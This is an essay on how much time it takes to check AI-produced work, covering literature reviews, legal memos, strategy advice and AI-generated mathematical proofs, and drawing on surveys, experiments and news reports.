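The survey can't show how common such ratios are. People had to compare the time they remembered spending on a check with the time they would have spent doing the work themselves, and such estimates can be far off. Lijo notes that the software developers in a METR study misjudged their own speedup from AI by about 40 percentage points. The article also leaves it unclear whether the 39% were describing their usual experience or a single bad one, and it doesn't break the answers down by task or by how carefully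 people checked. A vendor may also choose its questions with publicity in mind, though this result doesn't make AI look good.

The survey is better evidence that many workers feel they have lost time to checking. This doesn't contradict GDPval, because a worker whose tasks average a ratio of 0.27 can still remember a few that took longer to check than to do.

In the same survey, 34% said they forwarded AI-produced work without checking it, and 58% said there were no rules for checking such work. GDPval's graders were experienced professionals who had to justify their rankings in detail. An office worker with a deadline and no rules may well spend much less than 109 minutes checking a draft.

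## Why does checking a research summary or long analysis lead back to the sources?

How long a proper check takes depends on what the draft contains, and for a literature review we can add up the time. Suppose an education charity wants to know whether teenagers do better when school starts later in the morning. Without AI, a researcher there would need 40 hours: 12 to search the literature, 20 to read the studies and 8 to write the review. An AI system writes a review in a few minutes, with 120 factual claims and 60 sources. These figures and the times below are invented, but they show which parts of the work take the most time.

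| Question about the draft | What the researcher has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does each source exist? | Open 60 links, mostly with software | 15 minutes |
| Does the source support the claim? | Find the passage behind each of 120 claims, at 4 minutes each | 8 hours |
| Is the source reliable? | Look at the methods and later criticism of 60 sources, at 5 minutes each | 5 hours |
| Did the AI leave out studies that disagree? | Search the literature and screen the results again | 12 hours |
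| Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence? | Read the 15 main studies closely enough to weigh them, at 20 minutes each | 5 hours |

The total is a little over 30 hours, which gives a checking ratio of 0.76. If she stopped after matching every claim to its source, the ratio would be 0.21, but she would know nothing about the studies the AI had missed.

The full check repeats the search and most of the reading, so she avoids only the writing. After allowing 20 minutes for prompting, she saves just under a quarter of her 40 hours if the draft is good. If it's useless, she loses only about half an hour, because by the time she rejects it she has already found the studies and read most of them.

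### Software can check the links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses cited by AI systems open. When one didn't, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate pages that had gone offline from addresses that had probably never existed. In their comparison of ten systems, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The system with the worst results cited 113 addresses per question. It was one of the two *deep research* systems, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations.

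Rao and colleagues let three 2025 models correct their own citations using an 83-line program that runs the same test, and the share of broken links fell below 1%. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. In the charity's review, that would leave 6 to 12 links for the researcher to open herself.

When a model replaces dead links with ones that open, the links are easy to check, but the reader loses a sign that the rest of the draft may be careless too. The new page may not support the claim either.

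### Matching claims to sources takes longer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) split the answers of several public AI search and deep research systems into single statements and used a language model to judge whether each listed source supported each statement. For the deep research systems, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. The listed sources did not support 74.6% of the statements from You.com's system, or 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the model's judgements correlated only moderately with human checkers' (0.62), and the systems are now more than a year old. But even 80% citation accuracy would leave the charity's researcher with many claims to correct.

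In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors arise in three leading open-source deep research systems. In each system, some components search for pages and summarize them, others turn the summaries into notes, and a main component assembles the final report. For each of 20 research questions, the researchers sampled up to ten sentences from every component's output and compared them with the material the component had received.

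Components that worked on one document at a time did well. In MS-Agent, fewer than 1% of the sentences in single-document summaries had a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarized all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. The two systems use different models, which may explain part of the gap. The mistakes counted also include true statements with missing or incomplete citations, and the automated judge's labels matched those of human annotators for only 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, the difference is large, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes systems that summarize single papers increasingly well but have difficulty relating several to each other.

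The sentences most likely to be wrong are therefore also the slowest to check. The researcher can check the claim in the charity's review that grades rose by 2% in one district by looking up the figure. To check a claim that most studies find small gains that fade after a year, she has to open all of those studies and count.

Citation mistakes slow the reader down even when the claim is true. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the component that assembles the reports. About 31% of that component's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were faults in the citations. A reader who follows a wrong citation finds no support for the claim, and then has to work out whether the claim is false or the evidence is somewhere else.

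An estimate of four minutes per claim is probably too low. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a review that Claude wrote from the papers it had rated most relevant. The review seemed competent at first, but it had no direct quotations or page references, so a checker would have had to search each paper for the relevant passage.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how long checking takes. Experts spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims from deep research reports. That is about 25 minutes per claim, with roughly 17 spent on the first verdict and the rest on later rounds of review. The experts concentrated on important and risky claims and compared them with the wider literature as well as the cited source, so some of this time belongs to the later questions in the table. Even so, at 17 minutes each, the charity's 120 claims would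 take 34 hours to check, nearly as long as writing the review by hand.

### Finding what is missing means searching again

A researcher can follow every citation in the draft and still miss a study that the AI didn't find. To confirm that nothing important was left out, she has to choose search terms, go through the results and decide which studies matter, which is how she would have started without AI.

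Omissions are common enough to justify searching for them. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes a system that writes surveys of scientific literature. Its developers checked the output by hand and recorded 12 cases of missing key references and 13 of missing topics or sections, though these counts don't give an error rate. One cause they list is that the paper databases are incomplete. A person who repeats the search in the same database would miss the same papers, so a useful check may have to be wider than the original search.

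Omissions are also hard to notice from the text. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), human experts rated every AI-written literature review good or better, even though the reviews left out influential studies. The limited choice of archives may have caused some of the omissions, but the ratings still show that a review can read well despite gaps.

A reader can spot within a minute that an answer leaves out one side of a debate. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked the systems debate questions and counted an answer as one-sided if it didn't include statements both for and against. GPT-5's deep research answers were one-sided on 54.7% of these questions, and Copilot's on 94.8%. But an answer that mentions one weak objection and leaves out the three strongest would pass this test.

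Even a real source that supports the claim may be outdated or disputed, and the researcher may have to look for later papers to find out. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark tests every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. So published figures on citation accuracy don't cover everything a researcher would ordinarily check.

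### Every reader has to rebuild the argument

After checking the sources and finding the missing studies, the researcher still has to decide whether the conclusion follows. Ma's May 2026 position paper, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, explains why this is slow when the argument is written as prose. An author starts with something like a network, in which evidence supports claims and claims depend on assumptions. Writing it up as a sequence of sentences loses some of the connections. An assumption may go unstated, or a limitation may appear on page 9 without any link to the claim on page 2 that it weakens.

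To check the argument, a reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, work out the assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the text's conclusions. Each new reader has to do this again, so if the charity's researcher, her director and an outside funder all want to be sure, the same work is done three times.

A reader can at least ask a human author what the network was, but Ma suggests that AI-written text may never have had one. He also argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable work, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers much easier to check. In one response he describes, a leading preprint server began in October 2025 to require that computer science survey articles pass peer review before being submitted.

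Ma reports no measurements of checking time, but his explanation is convincing for the last question in the table. He proposes that authors record the network alongside the paper, which is one of several ways to make checking less work. That record would show how the included studies support the conclusion, but a reader would still have to search for studies the author left out.

### Experts miss many errors when they read

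Huang and colleagues also tested how well specialists check claims. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field, and each student chose the reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others, and they altered most of these hidden claims to contain an error of a kind that AI systems make. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

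The students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained a planted error, so somebody who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The students' score means they accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many sound claims they wrongly rejected. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI checkers, though the gain may partly reflect the extra time they had with the same claims. Older automated methods, which look up one fact at a time in short extracts from web pages, judged only 52.5% to 58.5% of claims correctly in a test on 621 of the 944.

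Studies of peer review at the *British Medical Journal* found the same weakness in expert reading before AI could write papers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two on average. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the journal's reviewers papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper and 3 in the third, and training made little difference.

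These counts may understate what reviewers can do, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. But someone using a literature review needs to know about all its serious errors, and a single careful reading will probably miss several.

### Do checks cancel the savings in law?

Legal research is a similar kind of summary, but the lawyer who signs it has a professional duty not to mislead the court. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, builds an argument on this duty in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). He defines the net value of AI as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification. He argues that lawyers have to verify everything because AI models have no built-in connection to the facts and users can't see how the models reach their answers. Any gain in efficiency then brings a correspondingly greater need to verify,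 and the net value is often negligible. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis.

His premise that legal AI makes serious errors is well supported, although the rates vary. He cites a study in which tools made for law firms gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that such studies are out of date and that general chatbots were never suitable for legal research. But the newer *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models did well on established principles of Indian contract law and much worse where Parliament had changed the statutes, with the rate of confident errors there peaking at 31.7%.

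Lawyers have to check what they file, but Slaw points out that they already check memos from junior colleagues, so not all of this checking is extra work created by AI. However, a junior colleague has normally read the cases before writing the memo, and a partner can ask what they contained. When AI drafts the memo, the partner may be the first person to read the cases.

The weakest step in Yuvaraj's argument is the claim that the work of checking rises in line with efficiency. Reading 25 cases takes the same time whether the AI wrote the memo in a minute or an hour, so a faster AI still saves a little more time. Higher stakes can require a more thorough check, but once the lawyer is redoing all the research, there is little more to check. So the argument works for legal tasks that take about as long to check as to do, and Yuvaraj would need to show that most legal tasks are like that.

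Nobody in this dispute has timed the checks. Slaw criticizes Yuvaraj for having no studies of how long lawyers take, but gives no timings for its own claim that editing an AI draft is faster than writing one. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* imagines AI replacing ten hours of legal research, after which a lawyer needs eight hours or more to verify the 25 citations. At eight hours, that is about 19 minutes per citation, which is plausible if the lawyer reads each case to see whether it supports the point.

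Those eight hours don't include searching for cases the AI missed. A reader who replied to Slaw's critique considers omissions as much of a burden as errors in the text. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. Their reasons included incomplete output, missed legal nuance and invented material.

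### The errors that opposing lawyers catch

In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings that included citations an AI tool had invented. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner raised the errors. The firm apologized to the judge on 18 April, about ten days after filing. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm admitted it hadn't properly reviewed the citations or followed its own protocols.

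This is weak evidence that checking legal work takes too much effort, because the most embarrassing errors were among the easiest to find. A lawyer with a good database can look up a citation and usually discover within minutes that the case isn't there. The commenter on Slaw's critique warns that it can take a while to be sure an invented case doesn't exist, but a lawyer who can't find a case can leave it out.

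Many of the firm's corrections fixed wrong page references or misdescribed holdings (the points of law a court decided), according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. A lawyer can correct a page reference by looking at the page, but has to read and understand the judgment to see that a memo misdescribes its holding.

Wrong legal reasoning can be harder still to detect. Suppose a memo cites a real case, describes it accurately and applies it to a contract dispute, but Parliament has since changed the rule. Checking the citations would not reveal the mistake. A lawyer would have to know the current law already or research the question again. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute reports in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers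 to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research, which effectively means researching the question again.

Court cases also have an opponent who is paid to look for mistakes. Even so, the public record of AI errors probably overrepresents invented citations relative to bad arguments, because it is easy to prove that a case doesn't exist, while a losing argument may look like ordinary advocacy.

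Consulting reports usually have no opponent. Yuvaraj mentions that the consulting firm Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government for a report with mistakes allegedly produced by AI. A research lab that Deloitte runs with HKU predicts in its note on verification that important errors eventually surface through rework, client complaints or failed audits. This is likely for errors visible on the page. But if a report reaches the wrong conclusion because it left out a study, the client may never learn that the study exists.

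## Can strategy, judgment and advice be checked before the outcome is known?

The charity's researcher can check a literature review, even if it takes her 30 hours, because the studies exist and she can read them. A recommendation, however, rests on a prediction of what will happen if somebody follows it. If the furniture company's director redoes the memo's analysis, she only gets a second prediction about the Polish shops. The company won't know the shops' profits until years after it signs the leases, and even then they may not show whether the memo was right.

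### A good decision can turn out badly

Suppose the plan has a 70% chance of making money and the company has no better plan. Opening the shops is then the right decision, but it would still fail three times in ten. The director sees only one result, so if the shops lose money, she can't tell whether the memo was careless or the company was unlucky.

She also never sees the results of the options she turned down. Even if the shops make a profit, the same money might have earned twice as much in Prague. If she rejects the memo, the shops never open, and she never learns whether they would have worked.

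People judge decisions by their results. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

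The physician knew the same things in both versions, and the odds were good. Even if the figure of 70 covers only patients who survive the operation, the man can expect 13.8 more years with surgery and 10 without.

The same students read both versions, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, across 140 such pairs, they rated the successful decision higher in 44% and the failed one higher in 9%. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people and had different people judge the versions with good and bad outcomes. The bias appeared again, even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

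Baron and Hershey also studied gambles for money in which people could see how the rejected option had turned out. People rated the decision more highly when that option had done badly. By the same logic, a rival's failure in Prague would make the Polish memo look better, although the memo itself was the same.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a reason to doubt the decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't. People can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. So if the shops fail, the director should trust the AI a little less next time. How much less depends on how many other results she has seen.

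### How long a track record takes

Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 60% of the time, while a coin toss gets 50%. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of mistaking luck for a real difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of decisions they need is then about

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

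The square roots measure how much a single result varies, first for the coin and then for the adviser. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The denominator is the gap between the adviser and the coin. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed | Years at ten decisions a year |
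|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 78 |
| 60% | 194 | 19 |
| 70% | 47 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 |

Shorter records make it easy to mistake luck for skill or to miss real skill. An adviser who flipped a coin for each decision would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. If a company tried ten such advisers, there would be an 85% chance that at least one had a record that good after a year. The adviser who is right 60% of the time would get five or fewer right in 37% of years.

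Nineteen years is an optimistic figure for strategy. The calculation assumes that each decision turns out clearly right or wrong, that one result doesn't affect another, and that somebody knows how the rejected option would have done. It also assumes that the adviser stays the same, but AI companies replace their models well within nineteen years, and one model's record may not apply to the next.

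Thousands of companies can ask the same model for advice. If 20 of them pooled ten comparable decisions each, they would have 200 results to judge its advice by once the outcomes were known. They would have to share results that companies often keep private, and agree on what counted as success.

Some businesses can collect large numbers of results on their own. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity (2025)* describes randomized experiments by an online retail platform on seven uses of generative AI. The smallest had 30,000 subjects and the largest up to 13 million. One two-month experiment tested a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. The groups differed only in whether they got the AI, so customers without it showed what would have happened otherwise. The retailer didn't need to judge the chatbot's sales technique by reading transcripts. The furniture company can't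 test its entry into Poland this way, because it can't observe the same country both with and without its shops.

### Forecasts that somebody can score

Forecasting questions come closer to this. A forecaster gives a probability for an event that will clearly have happened or not by a certain date. A common way to grade the answers is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower averages are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

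The director could turn parts of the memo into questions of this kind, such as whether shop rents in Warsaw will rise by more than 10% by the end of next year, or whether a particular competitor will open there first. Grading the answers takes almost no work and no expertise. An AI system can answer 200 such questions in an afternoon, whereas a human adviser might need months, so the main delay is waiting for the events. Questions about past events would avoid the wait, but the model's training data may include the answers.

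A good score would be evidence of the AI's judgment, but it would leave much of the memo untested. Skill at predicting next year's rents may not extend to profits in the third year. A recession could push the answers to dozens of the Polish questions in the same direction, so 200 of them might contain much less information than 200 unrelated ones. The central forecast, what the shops will earn if the company opens them, can't be checked if the company stays out. The director may also not think to include a question about a competitor that the memo overlooked.

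### Wrong advice that reads better

The next best thing to a real outcome is a business case with a known answer. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy. Of these, 373 had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, and interviews with company insiders that included details pointing to a different answer.

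The researchers and BCG designed the task so that GPT-4 would fail if a consultant simply pasted in the material. A third of the consultants worked without AI, a third could use GPT-4, and a third could use GPT-4 and also received videos and documents on how to prompt it.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Graders' score for coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
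| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting guidance | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

Both AI groups finished sooner but made more mistakes. Lijo calculates that this trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer takes less than about 48 minutes to fix. The group that received guidance on prompting did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, although that difference could be chance.

The last column matters most to someone in the director's position. Other BCG consultants and business students rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. They gave higher ratings to recommendations written with AI, whether those were right or wrong. Adding the estimated effect of AI to the average for wrong answers written without it gives wrong AI-assisted answers a score of about 6.8 to 7.1. Correct answers written without AI averaged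 6.0, so a reader who picked the best-argued recommendation would often have picked a wrong one.

These adjusted scores are rough, because only about 20 consultants got the task wrong without AI. The graders also weren't trying to find the right brand, which would have meant going through the spreadsheet and the interviews themselves. That took the consultants without AI about 38 minutes, so for this task, a check that could find the error would probably have taken about as long as the work.

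The other 385 consultants invented and marketed a new shoe, a job the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was good at it. AI raised the quality scores by more than 30% and made the consultants about 25% faster. But these scores also came from people reading the answers, and nobody made or sold the shoes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had shoe design experts grade the work again and took the experts' agreement as strong evidence that AI-generated content hadn't fooled the original graders. The agreement does show that specialists liked the ideas too, but not that customers would have bought the shoes.

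The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Today's models are far stronger and may well solve this case, so the error rates are little guide to how they would perform. The experiment also couldn't show how often GPT-4 gave bad advice, because it included only one task of this kind, which the researchers had picked to make it fail. The graders' preference is more likely to still apply, because newer models write at least as persuasively and still make mistakes.

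It's less clear why the consultants missed the error. They had some reason to be careful, since the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counted towards their bonus. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants relied on the AI too much. Lijo points out that the data also fit if the consultants knew the risk and thought a mistake would do them little harm.

### Advice that reached the profits

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied AI advice in real businesses, where advice can be judged by whether it makes money, unlike a brand recommendation in an experiment. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants, and gave a random half of them a GPT-4 business assistant on WhatsApp. The other half received business guides, which almost nobody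 seems to have used. The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before they got the assistant and four in the two months afterwards. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made owners whose businesses had been performing below the median do nearly 10% worse, while those above the median may have gained over 15%. The gain is less certain than the loss, because the range of plausible effects for the stronger owners in the 2024 analysis included zero.

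The stronger and weaker groups of owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from the assistant's answers which group an owner belonged to, and it did no better than chance. The groups differed in what they did with the advice. Each owner received about 24 suggestions on average and had to decide which to follow.

Among weaker owners, 51% of those with the assistant reported discounts or advertising, compared with 39% of those without it. Discounts and advertising reduce profits if they don't bring in enough extra customers. Stronger owners more often made changes specific to their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

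The advice "lower your prices" is easy to understand and sounds sensible, but whether it's right depends on the shop's margins, competitors and customers. The assistant had only the owner's description of these, so the owner had to supply the missing part of the analysis. Doing that properly takes much of the work of setting a price without AI.

The researchers conclude that the stronger owners had better judgment, which is plausible, but they didn't measure judgment directly. Stronger owners may also have had more money to try things, or customers who reacted differently. The researchers planned the comparison of stronger and weaker businesses in advance, but their comparison of what owners did with the advice was an exploratory analysis of the owners' own descriptions.

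Even a trial with hundreds of businesses and a comparison group could estimate only the average effect of having the assistant. It couldn't establish whether a particular milk seller should cut her prices.

Other trials end before the outcome is known. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI (2026)* compares 36 students who practised with Vantage, an AI tool, to 16 who didn't. Their business plans scored 67.6% and 60.5% on average, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The students who used Vantage may well have learned to write better plans, but a plan's score is weak evidence about the profits of the business, given that similar advice in the Kenyan trial went with gains for some owners and losses for others.

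### When experience can replace re-derivation

Some people can see at once that advice is bad. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds, asked when to trust such intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that signs the expert can see predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn what those signs mean. Fire commanders and chess players can meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure where there was nothing reliable to learn.

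When both conditions hold, experts can check some advice much faster than they could work it out themselves. Suppose an AI system suggests how much fish a restaurant should order for Friday. A manager who has placed that order every week for ten years can see in seconds, without calculating, that the amount is twice what she needs. She can do this because she has made the same decision about 500 times and learned by Saturday each time whether she was right.

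The furniture company's director may decide whether to enter a new country only twice in her career. The results take years and depend on exchange rates, competitors and luck as well as her decision, so her feeling that the memo is right is weak evidence that it is. She may still have useful experience with smaller questions in the memo. If she has negotiated dozens of leases, for example, she could quickly spot an unrealistic rent, although Polish rents may differ from those she knows.

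Quick feedback can also expose bad business decisions to people without expert intuition. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic gave its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model full control of a small vending business in its San Francisco office. The model sold items at a loss and gave products away. Anyone who compared the prices with the costs could see the mistake. An expansion plan, by contrast, can lose money for years while the losses still look like a normal cost of entering a new market.

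Experience judging human analysts helps less because, as Glyph warned, language models sound like experts whether or not they are right. The BCG graders gave high marks for coherence to AI-assisted recommendations that were wrong. So the director should rely more on her knowledge of furniture shops than on her sense of what a good memo looks like.

Being familiar with the work doesn't guarantee that people will check AI output well either. The BCG consultants were doing something close to their normal job, but with AI they still missed details that most of their colleagues found without it. Consultants may find out what a partner thinks of a recommendation before they find out how it affects the client. They would then learn from the partner's reaction how to write convincing recommendations, which is only part of giving good advice.

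### Human advice has the same defect

A human consultant's memo about Poland would be just as hard to check. The director couldn't see the rejected options or separate skill from luck. About 15% of the BCG consultants working without AI chose the wrong brand. Companies have bought such advice for decades, so it would be inconsistent to refuse AI advice only because nobody can verify it.

Comparing how often each adviser is right would be fairer, but a single company can't easily do it. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, telling them apart by the same standards as before requires about 356 decisions from each. Clients therefore rely on other protections, which economists have studied as part of the problem of *credence goods*, services whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them.

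Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers but can't tell whether the appendix was diseased. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) describes what can go wrong when the same expert diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. The expert can do more than the customer needs, do too little, or charge for work they didn't do.

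In their analysis, liability protects customers from getting too little work to solve the problem, because a driver can tell that the car still doesn't start. If customers can see what work the expert did, the expert can't charge them for different work. Strategy advice is harder to police than car repair. If the Polish shops lose money, the company can see the loss but not whether the adviser caused it.

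AI advice avoids one of these dangers. A consultancy that hopes to manage the expansion earns more if the company goes to Poland, whereas a general AI subscription usually costs the same whatever the AI recommends. That removes a motive to oversell, but the advice can still be wrong. Some of the four protections that clients use against bad human advice work better with AI than others.

**Licensing** shows that a doctor or lawyer has passed an examination, and an authority can take the licence away. Management consultants generally don't need a licence, so licensing never protected the director much. An AI system can pass written examinations too, but a pass may be weaker evidence of its ability. An examiner tests a sample of tasks and assumes that somebody who can do those can do similar ones. But AI can do well on one task and badly on another that looks equally difficult to people, which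 Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the "jagged technological frontier".

**Liability** carries over best when a professional puts their name to the advice. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief is still responsible for it, and a consultancy may have to refund a bad report, as Deloitte partly did in Australia. That gives the professional a reason to check the draft but doesn't make checking quicker, so they have to either do the work or accept the risk and charge for it. If the director gets the memo directly from a chatbot, no professional has accepted responsibility, and the provider's terms will often exclude liability. Even with a human adviser, she would have to show that the advice was careless and not just unlucky.

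**Reputation** is less informative than it looks, for the reasons given in the track-record calculation. A consultant with seven successes in ten may have been lucky, and outcome bias will make clients think better of her than her record justifies. Still, her reputation follows her for decades, and she loses work if clients stop trusting her. An AI provider also has a reputation to protect, but it rests on millions of different uses, so one failed expansion in Poland will hardly affect it. If somebody pooled results from many companies, buyers could learn much more about a model than they ever do about a single consultant.

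AI seems to have its greatest advantage in **second opinions**, since asking again costs almost nothing, but extra answers help less when they share the same mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%, of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one adviser. Three answers from one model, given the same prompt and market figures, are likely to be closer to the second case. Models from different companies may make more independent mistakes, but they learn from much of the same text.

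The director can get a more independent opinion from a second person who studies the Polish market without first reading the AI's memo. That person may find a competitor or a cost that the memo left out. But if they work as carefully as the first person would have, they will need the full ten hours.

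## Can new research by AI be judged without repeating it?

A second analyst can check the Polish memo only by studying the market again. People can check some new research without repeating it, even though nobody knows the answer yet. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, and researchers can score an experiment with a test they agreed on in advance. Neither method works for an open-ended paper, so an expert has to judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions. AI systems produced research of all three kinds in 2026, and people needed very different amounts of work to judge it.

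### Proofs that a computer can check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can break down. The company released the proof as a written paper and in Lean, a proof assistant that rejects any step that doesn't follow logically.

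According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the AI's dense, 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Normally they have to follow an argument before believing it. In February, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

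On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leike estimated that a machine-learning paper takes 12 hours to review. At that rate, the manuscripts would take 8,664 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person, and major mathematical results usually take much longer than 12 hours each.

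Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI is adding more. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI says the manuscripts without Lean proofs may contain errors, and that the independent advisory group the company consulted hasn't endorsed the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed them, but this is hard to believe because OpenAI itself hadn't fully checked the manuscripts.

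### What Lean leaves to people

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the intended problem.

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody carelessly defined "prime" in the Lean file so that every odd number counted. The proof would then be easy, since any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. Lean would accept the proof, but the real conjecture would still be open.

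Checking a theorem's statement can be quick even when its proof is enormous, because a reader needs only the statement and the definitions it uses. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had found every step valid. Mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared months earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, who hadn't finished writing, but the difference in checking time is still huge.

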